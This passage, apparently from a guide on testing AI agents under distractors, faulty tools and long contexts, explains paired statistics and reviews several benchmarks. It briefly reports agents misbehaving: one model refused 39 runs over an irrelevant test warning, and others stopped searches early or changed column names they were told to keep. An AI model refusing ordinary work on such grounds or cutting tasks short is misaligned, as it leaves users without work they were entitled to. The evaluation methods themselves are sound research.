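Token limits are harder to equalise. The model processes its history again at each step, so a long history uses more tokens even if the agent takes no extra steps. In Chang and colleagues' loaded sessions, the resumed work on the main task alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as a complete quiet session. It is usually better to set the same limit on steps or time in both conditions and report how many tokens each one uses.

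Sometimes the load is a difference in resources between the quiet and loaded runs. Zhu and colleagues give each run four processors and 8 GiB of memory. A task running alone can use all of this, while tasks in a stream have to share it. They disclose this and describe the isolated runs as a reference for capability, not as a comparison with equal resources, which seems right.

Accidental differences between the quiet and loaded runs are more worrying. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations. Extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes up to about three times the specified resources, but beyond that it helped agents solve problems they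 could not solve before. A tester who ran the quiet tasks on a large server and the loaded ones on a small server could therefore measure a loss of several points even if the load had no effect.

### Graders that did not run

Zhu and colleagues found 153 scores of zero from graders that had never run, which they call false zeros. They identified these by looking for grader output with no line of test results. Searching for error messages would have been less reliable because the wording varies between graders. There were 101 false zeros in stream runs and 52 in isolated runs, concentrated in ten tasks.

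The cause was a setting lost when Zhu and colleagues combined the tasks into workloads. The original graders ran in a separate environment with the necessary testing software, but the combined version ran them in the container the agent had used, which lacked that software. Some reference solutions installed the software themselves, so the solvability check passed even though the grader could not score an agent's work. An eleventh task used a language model as its judge, but the test environment did not provide the access key the judge needed. None of that task's 189 recorded scores was above zero, even when the agent had produced the requested file.

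Zhu and colleagues removed all eleven tasks from both conditions. Removing only the false zeros would have left the two conditions with different sets of runs. The exclusion changed which model had the second-smallest loss on heavy workloads, from Kimi-K3 to GLM-5.3. A tester can catch most such faults earlier by submitting one correct and one wrong result from a machine in the state an agent would leave it in.

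The grader should assess what the agent did, not what it reported. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluations gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome to grade is whether the reservation exists in the database. Li and colleagues take this approach by comparing the services' databases before and after each run.

If a person or a language model has to judge the result, the tester should check that two judges agree. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for deployment decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In a loading test, it makes sense to check agreement separately for quiet and loaded runs, because a model may make more mistakes judging a long, cluttered transcript than a short one, and those mistakes would look like an effect of loading on the agent. Showing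 the judge only the finished work reduces this risk.

### Faults, repeats and logs

A run can fail because the agent made a mistake or because the testing system broke. Chang and colleagues repeat a run only after confirming a fault outside the agent's control, such as a machine that fails to start, and they repeat it at most twice. Timeouts, invalid submissions and model errors count as failures. If only the grader broke, they regrade the saved submission without giving the agent another attempt.

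It is not always clear which trials to exclude from scoring. Zhu and colleagues left 36 of 1,345 trials unscored, 34 because the harness failed and two because the model refused to continue. Two refusals make little difference to the results, but an office would regard them as failures, and if a load made refusals common, excluding them would hide the effect the tester wanted to measure. If tool failures are themselves the load, the harness should label each one it introduces so that the tester can tell it apart from a real outage.

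The same agent may also succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repair tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked for each task. Results on a single workload can vary far more, as when Kimi-K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three identical repeats of one of Zhu and colleagues' workloads.

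Chang and colleagues ran each task once per condition, Wang and colleagues four times and Li and colleagues five. Running 200 tasks once each can give a fair estimate of the average loss, but it reveals little about any single task. Li and colleagues caution that results for single tasks remain noisy even with five repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that paired comparisons combined with averaging over repeated runs can detect differences several times smaller. Repeats reduce only the noise in the answers, so a tester who wants to generalise to new work also needs more tasks.

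Some of the repeats are best used to compare the quiet condition with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model with no true difference between them. A tester can run the quiet tasks twice and analyse the second set as if it were loaded. If the second set shows a loss of 5 points, a loss of 6 points under loading is not very convincing. Running quiet and loaded tasks in random order also helps, because a temporary slowdown at the model provider then affects both conditions.

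The last check is to read the logs, which can reveal problems that the scores do not. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had refused 39 runs in one harness after a warning from the simulated services that authentication was disabled. The warning came from the test environment and was unrelated to the office work, and the same model ignored it in another harness.

To find faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which stronger agents did worse. They then had language models review the logs, and checked the results by hand. In a loading test, reviewers should read the pairs with different outcomes most closely, checking that the load arrived, that the agent encountered it, and that the failure was related to it. Keyword searches are a poor substitute for this reading. In one group of 15 runs, phrases about running out of memory appeared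 1,807 times, but Zhu and colleagues could confirm only one such event in their whole collection. Most of the phrases came from agents speculating about why something had gone wrong.

### What counts as success

The simplest rule is to grade only the final outcome. Wang and colleagues add a stricter score that also requires a valid path. It gives each step i of a run a value of 1 if the step is consistent with the task and 0 if the added noise has led the agent astray. The score for the run is

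SGA = (I_1 × I_2 × … × I_T) × I_task

where T is the number of steps and I_task is 1 if the final outcome is correct. A single zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. An agent that guesses the recipient of a confidential report and happens to be right would pass on outcome but fail on this score.

Failing a run for any rejected step is sensible if a bad step could do harm, but it penalises long runs. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, independently of each other. A correct run of 20 steps then passes 82% of the time, and a correct run of 40 steps only 67%. If the load doubles the number of steps from 20 to 40, the score falls by 15 percentage points even though every run was correct. It is safer to report the outcome score as the main result with the stricter score beside it, and to check how often the judge rejects valid steps.

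Tasks that the agent never starts should count as failures. If an agent receives 20 requests, starts ten and completes eight, its success rate is 40%. Dividing by the ten it started would give 80% and reward it for ignoring half the work. Zhu and colleagues score every task in the workload for this reason, and Chang and colleagues keep all 200 tasks in the denominator even if a session ends early.

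A scoring rule that applies to only one condition needs care. In stream runs, Zhu and colleagues gave no credit for tasks completed after memory use exceeded 8 GiB, although the machine did not enforce that limit. On heavy workloads, this reduced the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved in full from 68% to 60%. A real machine might have such a limit, but the 8-point drop comes from the rule rather than from faulty work.

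Success rates also leave out harm and cost. Li and colleagues therefore report the success rate on ordinary tasks and, on safety tasks, the rates of unsafe actions and proper completion. The completion rate is necessary because an agent that does nothing takes no unsafe actions. If a load lowers both unsafe actions and safe completions, the agent has probably become less active rather than more careful.

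To measure resource use, Wang and colleagues report the average numbers of tokens and steps. Zhu and colleagues combine success and time in a throughput ratio, which is retention multiplied by the speedup from running tasks in a stream instead of in isolation. In their example, an agent earns 80% of the available credit in 100 minutes when tasks run one at a time, and 60% in 40 minutes when they arrive in a stream. Retention is 0.75 (60/80) and the speedup is 2.5 (100/40), so the ratio is about 1.9. The agent delivers nearly twice as much correct work per minute but fails a larger share of the requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a failure is, so evaluators should report retention and speedup separately.

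### A paired analysis of 200 tasks

Suppose a tester runs 200 matched tasks once in each condition, with these invented results:

| | Solved when loaded | Failed when loaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved when quiet | 75 | 35 | 110 |
| Failed when quiet | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 87 | 113 | 200 |

The quiet success rate is 55% and the loaded rate is 43.5%, so the loss is 11.5 percentage points and retention is 0.79. The 12 tasks solved only under load may reflect variation between runs rather than a benefit from the load. Comparing two quiet sets would also show some tasks solved in only one of them.

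McNemar's test uses only the 47 tasks with different outcomes. If the load made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 47 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (35 − 12) / √(35 + 12) = 23 / 6.86 ≈ 3.4

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 1,200 tests. The load almost certainly lowered success, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss is wide, from about 5 to 18 points. This formula is less reliable when few pairs differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and found the exact conditional version too conservative. They recommend an adjusted version, the mid-p test, which most statistics packages or a spreadsheet can calculate.

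An unpaired analysis would compare 110 successes out of 200 quiet runs with 87 out of 200 loaded runs, as if they came from unrelated tasks. The loss would still be 11.5 points, but z would fall to 2.3 and the interval would widen to about 2 to 21 points. This is because the unpaired test counts differences in difficulty between tasks as noise, even though both conditions contain the same tasks. It would need about 445 tasks in each condition to match the precision of the paired analysis. Pairing helps more when a task's two outcomes agree more often, and it would not help at all if the quiet result gave no information about the loaded one.

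Testing many agents or loads also raises the chance of a false alarm. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compared 11 configurations of coding agents on 110 tasks, for a total of 55 pairwise tests. In one test, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude Fable 5 did not (p = 0.024). Correcting for the 55 tests raised the p value to 0.482, and the benchmark counts the result as a tie. A tester who tries five loads on six agents makes 30 comparisons and needs the same kind of correction.

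### Runs that share a workload

McNemar's test assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. That is reasonable if each loaded task has its own session, but not if the agent handles 20 tasks in one session. Suppose the harness compacts the history badly after the fifth task and the agent then fails the other 15. McNemar's test would count these as 15 independent failures, although they all have the same cause.

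The remedy is to resample whole workloads. Suppose the 200 tasks came from ten workloads of 20. The analyst draws ten workloads at random, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and keeps every task and repeat from each workload drawn, in both conditions. They then calculate the loss, repeat the procedure several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Zhu and colleagues use 4,000 resamples.

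The correction can be large. If the differences between quiet and loaded results have a correlation of just 0.1 within a workload, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 1.7. The z of 3.4 then falls to about 2.0, which is barely significant. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free software library for such comparisons, cites Miller's finding that standard errors calculated this way can be more than three times the usual ones.

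Tasks can also be related without sharing a session. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents configure software environments, and the tasks in each of its 14 families share a workspace structure. To compare two models, the benchmark takes the differences between their scores and reverses the signs of all those in a family together. It does this for every possible combination of families. The p value is the share of the 16,384 combinations that give an overall difference at least as large as the observed one.

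This method also shows why a handful of workloads is too few. With five, there are only 32 combinations, and the smallest possible two-sided p value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so no loss, however large, could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhu and colleagues have five heavy workloads and describe their intervals for them as a coarse check. For a fixed number of tasks, more workloads with fewer tasks in each are therefore better, provided the smaller workloads still contain the load the tester wants to study. In the example, 20 workloads of ten tasks would raise z from 2.0 to about 2.4.

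## Adding distractors and unreliable tools

The easiest loads to add to a matched pair are text the agent does not need, files it should ignore and tools that fail. Suppose a manager asks an office assistant to send a customer the current price list. In the quiet condition, the folder holds one price list, the contacts hold one address for the customer, and every tool works. The grader checks which file went to which address. A tester can add obstacles to this task in four ways without changing the correct result.

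### Four disturbances for one task

The simplest disturbance is irrelevant text, such as a long conversation about office parking before the request. The agent loses nothing by ignoring it. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) use a simple method to produce such text for their benchmark, NoisyBench. They draw documents at random from a question-answering dataset and conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

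Plausible but wrong text is harder to dismiss. An email from last spring might list version 3 as the current price list, although version 5 has since replaced it. The task stays solvable only if the agent can tell which version is right, for example from the date on the email. Lee and colleagues had a language model write a misleading passage for each question in their benchmark. They then filtered out distractors that could help with the answer, which removed 2.7% of the dataset.

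Testers can clutter an agent's files with backups, old drafts and copies with similar names. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates such files from a fixed random seed, so that others can reproduce them, and doesn't change the files the task needs. Testers can also disrupt what appears on a screen, for example with a pop-up that covers the send button or a page that loads late. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates these conditions by inserting scripts into saved copies of real websites and by changing the source code of Android apps.

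Tools can fail openly or return something misleading. Wang and colleagues drew ten categories of disturbance from logs of agent use, and they illustrate both kinds of failure with an airline reservation tool. In the undisturbed run, the tool reports an economy ticket with one bag. In the disturbed versions, it returns a "service unavailable" error, omits the cabin class, adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags, or reports a first-class ticket with three bags. The false ticket is a fair test only if the agent can find the correct details elsewhere.

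Niu and colleagues give a good method for causing brief failures. Every 45 seconds, a program may break the lookup of web addresses (probability 0.35), slow the connection (0.45) or block some destinations (0.25). Each fault lasts between 6 and 10 seconds. The program logs every fault and does not disrupt the connection to the language model. However, slower agents meet more faults. Running on the same model, DuMate took 1,039 seconds per task on average and Claude Code took 464, so the program had about 23 chances per task to disrupt DuMate and 10 to disrupt Claude Code. Tying the faults to particular calls, such as the first and fifth search, would avoid this.

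### Noise tuned to do harm

Wang and colleagues applied their disturbances to 25 model configurations. The tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, from VitaBench, which covers everyday services such as food delivery, and from two sets of questions that require searching. This formula describes their search for the most harmful noise:

θ* = argmax_θ L(A, G(x; θ)), provided the task stays solvable

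Here x is a user message or tool result, G is the model that rewrites it, and θ is the text of G's instructions. A is a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, and L measures how far A's performance falls. After finding the most harmful instructions, the researchers used them unchanged for every agent.

The average fall of 20.8% is a percentage of the score without noise. The fall was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on the search questions. Noise in tool results lowered scores more than noise in user messages, but the size of the gap depended on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.42 under tool noise and to 0.56 under user noise. The gap was much smaller on VitaBench, where the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.32 under tool noise and to 0.33 under user noise.

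Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often repair a muddled request from general knowledge but cannot guess what a database contains. That seems right, and the results in *ToolRobustBench* (2026) are consistent with it. In 15,456 tests, each with one family of disturbance, agents that scored well without disturbances did much worse with them, especially when the disturbance affected the output of tools. In the same benchmark, performance under a mixture of disturbances could not be inferred from the more harmful one alone, so a tester who expects two together should test them together.

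Wang and colleagues found that execution failures were the most damaging tool problem, with an average score of 0.31. But in tasks about shops and restaurants, incomplete results did more harm on average than outright failures. GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 41% when tools failed and to 13% when they returned partial data. This may be because the agent can see from an error message that something is missing.

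It seems safer to treat ambiguous and contradictory user instructions as about equally harmful, although the paper ranks contradiction as the most harmful problem on the user's side and describes the effect of ambiguity as limited. In retail tasks, ambiguity did more harm than contradiction in all 17 configurations, with average scores of 54% for ambiguity and 58% for contradiction, against 72% in the quiet condition. In the shop and restaurant tasks, contradiction was slightly worse, at 37% against 39%. The results for redundant tool output also need caution, because the shop and restaurant scores match the quiet scores to the decimal in all 16 configurations, which independent runs would almost never produce.

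Timing also mattered, with most models doing worst when the noise arrived in the middle of a run. Wang and colleagues think that agents are cautious early on and have few choices left near the end, but in the middle they accept new information as reliable and build on it. They did not test this explanation separately. Another possibility is that the most important lookups tend to happen in the middle, so noise there affects more valuable information. In a matched pair, it makes sense to trigger the disturbance at an event, such as the first time the agent opens the contacts, because two runs rarely reach the same point at the same step.

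Because of this tuning, the figures are useful for finding weaknesses quickly but do not estimate how much performance would drop in ordinary office use. It is also unclear how well the tuning worked, because o3 kept 81% of its noise-free score under tool noise on τ²-bench, a larger share than any other configuration.

### Why the kind of distractor matters more than the amount

Lee and colleagues used several kinds of ordinary distractors, so their results can be compared more directly. They ran seven models on 11 datasets, with 2,766 examples in each condition. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. MultihopRAG contains questions that require combining several documents, AIME25 is a mathematics competition, and in the retail tasks the model uses tools to serve customers.

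| Added material | Reported average | Ordinary average | MultihopRAG | AIME25 | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 80.2 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 74.8 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 70.4 |
| Random conversation | 62.5 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 40.0 |
| Plausible wrong material | 48.0 | 57.0 | 33.0 | 83.2 | 25.2 |

The reported averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores and so make the drops look larger. When plausible but wrong material is added, the reported average drops by about 30 points and the ordinary average by 23. This inflation is greater for weak models. Lee and colleagues' headline drop of up to 80% comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose ordinary average fell by 45%.

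Still, the order of the rows is informative. A model can set aside a random document because it seldom offers an answer to the question, but a misleading passage offers a wrong answer, and the model has to work out which answer to trust. This would explain why wrong material did severe harm on MultihopRAG, where the answer has to come from documents, but no more harm than a random document on AIME25, where the problem contains everything needed. The effect of irrelevant material also depends on the task. The random conversation barely affected the MultihopRAG score but nearly halved the retail score, perhaps because an old conversation is easy to confuse with the customer's current one.

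The usual pattern has exceptions here as well. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents but only to 63.3 with wrong material. It is therefore worth testing several kinds of distractor rather than relying on the usual pattern.

There is less evidence that the amount of distracting material matters. Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors by how similar they were, and accuracy fell as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, which they take as a sign that distractor length was not the main problem, though answer length does not measure accuracy. When they raised the number of misleading passages from zero to ten, the models' certainty in their answers fell steadily, so the amount probably matters too, at least when the material is misleading.

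*LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated attacks on a company, separates the two. One version triples the amount of harmless activity that looks suspicious, and another triples the number of events per employee, while the attacks and the agents stay the same. Someone testing an office agent could do something similar with four loaded conditions: a short or long conversation about parking, and a short or long series of out-of-date emails about prices.

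### Whether reasoning models build on the noise

Lee and colleagues argue that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mistake distractors for clues and build on them. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in their transcripts and suggest that models learn it from cleaned training data, in which everything in the prompt usually matters.

Some evidence supports this account. When a distractor resembled the question more closely, models wrote longer reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. In tests on simple arithmetic, a small model put more attention weight on the distractor when it answered incorrectly. The best evidence comes from an intervention by Lee and colleagues, who trained models with a reward for picking out the useful passage. The share of distracted reasoning fell and accuracy rose.

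This shows that distractors appear in models' reasoning, but not that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to them. All seven models in Lee and colleagues' main comparison reason before answering, so it has no baseline without reasoning. The questions with the most similar distractors may also have been harder even without the distractors.

A better test is to compare versions of the same model with and without reasoning, and Wang and colleagues report eight such pairs. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, the reasoning version kept a larger share of its noise-free score in six of the eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. Under user noise, the pairs split evenly. These results fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are less robust in most scenarios. The account seems to describe how some failures happen, but it is not a good reason to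 turn reasoning off. A tester can check the account by reading the failed loaded runs and counting how many relied on a fact that appears only in the distractor.

### Clutter and the harness

Niu and colleagues tested five harnesses, all running Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks they reconstructed from real user sessions. The score for each task gives 30% weight to a checklist and 70% to a language model's judgement of the finished work, so it is not a success rate. The benchmark has several levels of clutter, and the highest disturbs nearly every file in the workspace.

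| Harness | Score at the normal level (%) | Loss at the highest level (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 81.8 | 20.08 | 0.75 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 18.53 | 0.77 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 10.45 | 0.87 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 9.49 | 0.84 |
| DuMate | 85.5 | 1.67 | 0.98 |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences must come largely from the harness, which controls things like which files the model sees first, how search results appear and how much old material stays in the context. Hermes, Claude Code and OpenCode were within two points of each other at the normal level, but OpenCode lost only about half as much as the other two. A result for "Opus 4.8 under clutter" would therefore mean little without the name and version of the harness. An office should repeat its test when either the model or the harness changes.

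DuMate's win calls for some suspicion. The benchmark's tasks came from DuMate's own users, and several of the benchmark's authors work at Baidu. At least three of its authors, including a corresponding author, also co-wrote the paper it cites for DuMate, so the team was testing a system that some of its members had helped to build. DuMate may well handle clutter better because its developers had seen so much of it, but a buyer should wait for someone else to repeat the comparison. The case for testing the harness does not depend on DuMate, because losses among the other four still ranged from 9.49 to 20.08 points.

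The losses also leave out part of the effect of load, because the normal level already contains old files and temporary notes from the original sessions, along with missing software and network faults. The benchmark has no condition with a clean workspace and working tools, so it measures only the effect of making an already messy workspace worse.

Lee and colleagues found another effect of the harness when they connected their models to tools such as a document search and a calculator through smolagents, a software library for building agents. This raised scores in the quiet condition, but with each of the three kinds of distractor, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. They attributed this to agents trusting whatever their tools return and carrying early mistakes into later steps. A developer who compared the two set-ups only in quiet conditions would have chosen the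 one that did worse with distractors.

### Noise on the screen

Wu and colleagues built 42 types of interface noise to test agents that operate websites and apps. They ran seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 mobile tasks. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5, and the other used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at each task in each condition, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded. People completed a sample of the noisy tasks within the same ten-step limit, which is a sensible check that the tasks were solvable.

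All seven agents did worse under noise. The two mobile agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each passed 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) without noise, but with noise they passed nine (25.7%) and three (8.6%), respectively. A buyer who saw only the quiet scores would have had no reason to prefer either. With so few tasks, though, the difference under noise is only suggestive. An exact McNemar test would give a p value between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on how many tasks both agents passed under noise. A larger set of mobile tasks could show whether the difference is real.

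Counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds can also make a loss look smaller. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of single attempts in the quiet condition and 70% under noise. If the attempts are independent, it passes 99.9% and 97.3% of tasks, so the loss shrinks from 20 points to less than three. An office that gives the agent only one attempt at each task should measure success on single attempts.

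Timing problems, including delays and interruptions such as an incoming call, reduced the pass rate the most, by 35.3% relative to undisturbed runs. Changes to what the interface meant, such as misleading labels, reduced it by 26.7%, changes to how controls responded by 23.1%, and changes to appearance by 16.0%. A tester who adds only visual noise, which is probably the easiest kind to make, may therefore underestimate the loss.

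Wu and colleagues also measured safety as the share of runs in which the agent avoided specified unsafe actions and their consequences. Every agent scored lower with noise. Claude's computer-use agent fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, while Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent fell from 100% to 80.0% and 54.3%, respectively. Part of the fall may come from new opportunities to do harm, since some of the noise consists of deceptive elements, such as a fake search bar, that a clean page doesn't have. Users face the added risk whatever its cause, but a tester who wants to know whether noise makes an agent generally careless should also count unsafe actions that were possible in both conditions.

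### When added material seems to help

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the maintenance of industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool data centres. A coordinating agent hands work to specialist agents. Some models did slightly better when the benchmark included distractor agents.

A slight improvement may just be variation between runs. Patel and colleagues report success from single agent runs. They ran the judge five times on each result, which reduces noise in the judging but not in the agent's behaviour. They also set the agents' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token but does not guarantee identical runs. Suppose the test covered all 141 scenarios in the benchmark, and 28 of them would come out differently if the agent ran again. Chance could then move the score by about 7 percentage points in either direction.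 A slight gain falls well within that range, so it is weak evidence that distractors help.

In Wang and colleagues' food delivery tasks, redundant information from the user raised the score in 13 of 17 configurations, with o3 going from 39% to 56%. The added text may have helped. In the example they print, the redundant version asks the same question twice, which could make the request clearer. The quiet scores also look unstable. Qwen3-Max's quiet score on delivery tasks is 27.0% in the user noise results and 47.5% in the tool noise results. If the baseline can move by 20 points, a gain of 17 points may not be real. Comparing two sets of quiet runs would show how much the baseline varies, and someone should also read the added text to check that it doesn't help the agent.

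### Remedies for distraction

The evidence that changing the prompt helps models cope with distractors is weak. Lee and colleagues tried a prompting method meant to help models find and use information in large collections of documents. With plausible but wrong material present, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 24.6 to 25.0. Fine-tuning the model on examples with distractors lowered the score to 16.7. In their tests, software that rewrites the prompt or keeps notes for the model also helped little, because it sometimes discarded information the task needed.

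Reinforcement learning worked better. Rewarding correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful passage raised it to 33.4. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained less, going from 41.6 to 44.4 with both rewards. Lee and colleagues report a much bigger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 scores behind the 55.5 figure average 44.7.

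These scores were all measured under load, so they don't show whether the training made the models harder to distract or just better in general. Lee and colleagues say that it improved quiet performance too. To tell the two effects apart, a tester needs quiet and loaded runs, each with and without the training. If the quiet score rises from 60% to 70% and the loaded score from 40% to 50%, the agent has become more useful but still loses 20 points under load.

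Separate memory systems could keep old information out of the way by storing facts and retrieving them when needed. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on histories in which facts change repeatedly, such as successive versions of a Wikipedia article. The memory systems beat simpler methods by 9.9% on short, simple histories but did 3.0% worse on longer ones. About 77% of their operations added new entries, while updates and deletions were much rarer, so a system can easily keep the old price list alongside the new one.

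Letting agents ask questions may help when the request itself is unclear. Patel and colleagues let specialist agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification, and task completion rose from 59% to 66% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The increase is about ten of 141 scenarios, so by the same calculation as before, it is close to what chance could produce.

The usual remedies for a failing tool are to retry after a pause or use another source. Niu and colleagues examined 50 incomplete runs each from DuMate and Claude Code, and attributed 12 of DuMate's and three of Claude Code's to the environment or missing software. In one of these runs, DuMate had to write a report on a Chinese power company, but its web search and the backup service both failed. It tried other sources, then delivered the report with the news and sentiment sections marked as unverifiable. The task counts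 as a failure, but an office would much rather receive that report than one with invented news. A test of unreliable tools should therefore record both whether the agent finished the task and whether it reported what it couldn't verify.

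## Lengthening the context and the task

An agent can fail at a long job even when the folder is tidy and the tools work. Suppose the office asks its assistant to check 40 supplier invoices in order and keep a running total. By the last invoice, the context holds the text of the other 39, and the total depends on 39 earlier additions, one of which may be wrong. If the final total is wrong, you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent struggled with the amount of text, had more chances to make a mistake, or built on an early error. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because trimming the history might help with the amount of text but won't correct a wrong subtotal.

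### Varying one thing at a time

The amount of text is the easiest of these to vary, because the tester can add material without changing the task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to easy tasks with step-by-step instructions. With 200,000 tokens of random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, although their developers advertise context windows of one million and two million tokens respectively. Both models declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, so a tester should put the padding where old material would appear in real use, which in office work is usually before the request. Models' refusal behaviour can also shift as the context grows.

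The number of steps is harder to vary on its own, because every step adds text. The tester can compensate with filler. If each lookup adds 1,000 tokens, a run with 4 lookups and 16,000 tokens of filler ends at 20,000 tokens, as does a run with 16 lookups and 4,000 tokens of filler. If the 16-lookup run does worse, the amount of text is an unlikely explanation, because its context never exceeds 20,000 tokens and is far shorter for most of the run. The two runs are not a matched pair, since a task with 16 lookups has different requirements from a task with 4. To see whether a load does more harm on longer tasks, the tester needs one run without the load and one with it at each number of steps.

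To study the effect of earlier errors, the tester can stop a run halfway, save its state and make two copies. In one copy, the tester changes a single figure in the agent's notes, such as the subtotal after invoice 20. Both copies then continue with the same amount of text and the same remaining work. The first 20 invoices have to stay in the folder so that the agent can discover the mistake and the task remains solvable.

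### LOCA-bench: a bigger environment for the same request

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lengthens the context by enlarging the environment that the agent explores. It adapts 15 tasks from an earlier benchmark and provides simulated services for them, including email, calendars and an online shop. In one task, the agent must find the dates of final exams on a course website and in emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. A generator uses templates to fill the services with courses, announcements and messages. Changing its settings makes the environment bigger without changing the wording of the request.

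A script measures an environment's size by making the tool calls that would reveal everything the agent needs to read, then counting the tokens in the combined results. Zeng and colleagues used seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and five versions of each task per size, giving 75 runs per model at each size. Another script compares the final state of the services with the correct one.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8K (%) | 64K (%) | 128K (%) | 256K (%) | Loss, 8K to 256K (points) | Retention |
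|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 81.3 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 50.7 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 46.7 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 64.0 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 70.7 | 0.07 |
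| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 72.0 | 0.04 |

Five of the seven models scored above 70% in the smallest environment, and none reached 22% in the largest. Results in the smallest environment also poorly predicted how the models would rank in larger ones. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 24 points at 8K but no longer led at 128K. Kimi K2 Thinking succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5.2 at 8K, but only about a fifth as often at 128K.

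Part of the fall comes from the size of the context window. When a run outgrew the window, the harness dropped the oldest text. Claude Opus 4.5's runs at 128K averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice what its window holds, so the agent often had to look things up again. GPT-5.2's runs at that size averaged 141,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 101,000, well inside their windows. Their scores still fell by 33 and 43 points between 8K and 128K, which is better evidence that models do worse in a large environment even when the history fits.

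Those losses still can't be attributed to longer text alone. The request and the grading rule stay the same, but an environment with more courses can also have more exams to find and more rows to fill in correctly, so the number of steps probably grows along with the text. To isolate the effect of the text, a tester could keep the relevant exams fixed and add only irrelevant announcements and emails, which the generator has a setting for.

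The transcripts are useful for deciding what to look for in failed runs. In one run, the agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Stopping early seems to be common, since for most models the number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment up to 96K and then levelled off. Other agents ignored exam dates in emails or changed column names they had been told to keep. One correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

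### AgentLongBench: up to four million tokens

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer histories, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. They are logs of a guessing game in which a player has to identify a hidden item, such as a particular Pokémon, and is told after each wrong guess which attributes match. A program plays the game and saves the log, and the models then answer questions about the log. Every model reads the same log, so a model's own earlier mistakes can't affect its score. But this also means that the benchmark tests how well a model reads the record of a long run, and gives little evidence of how well it would carry one out.

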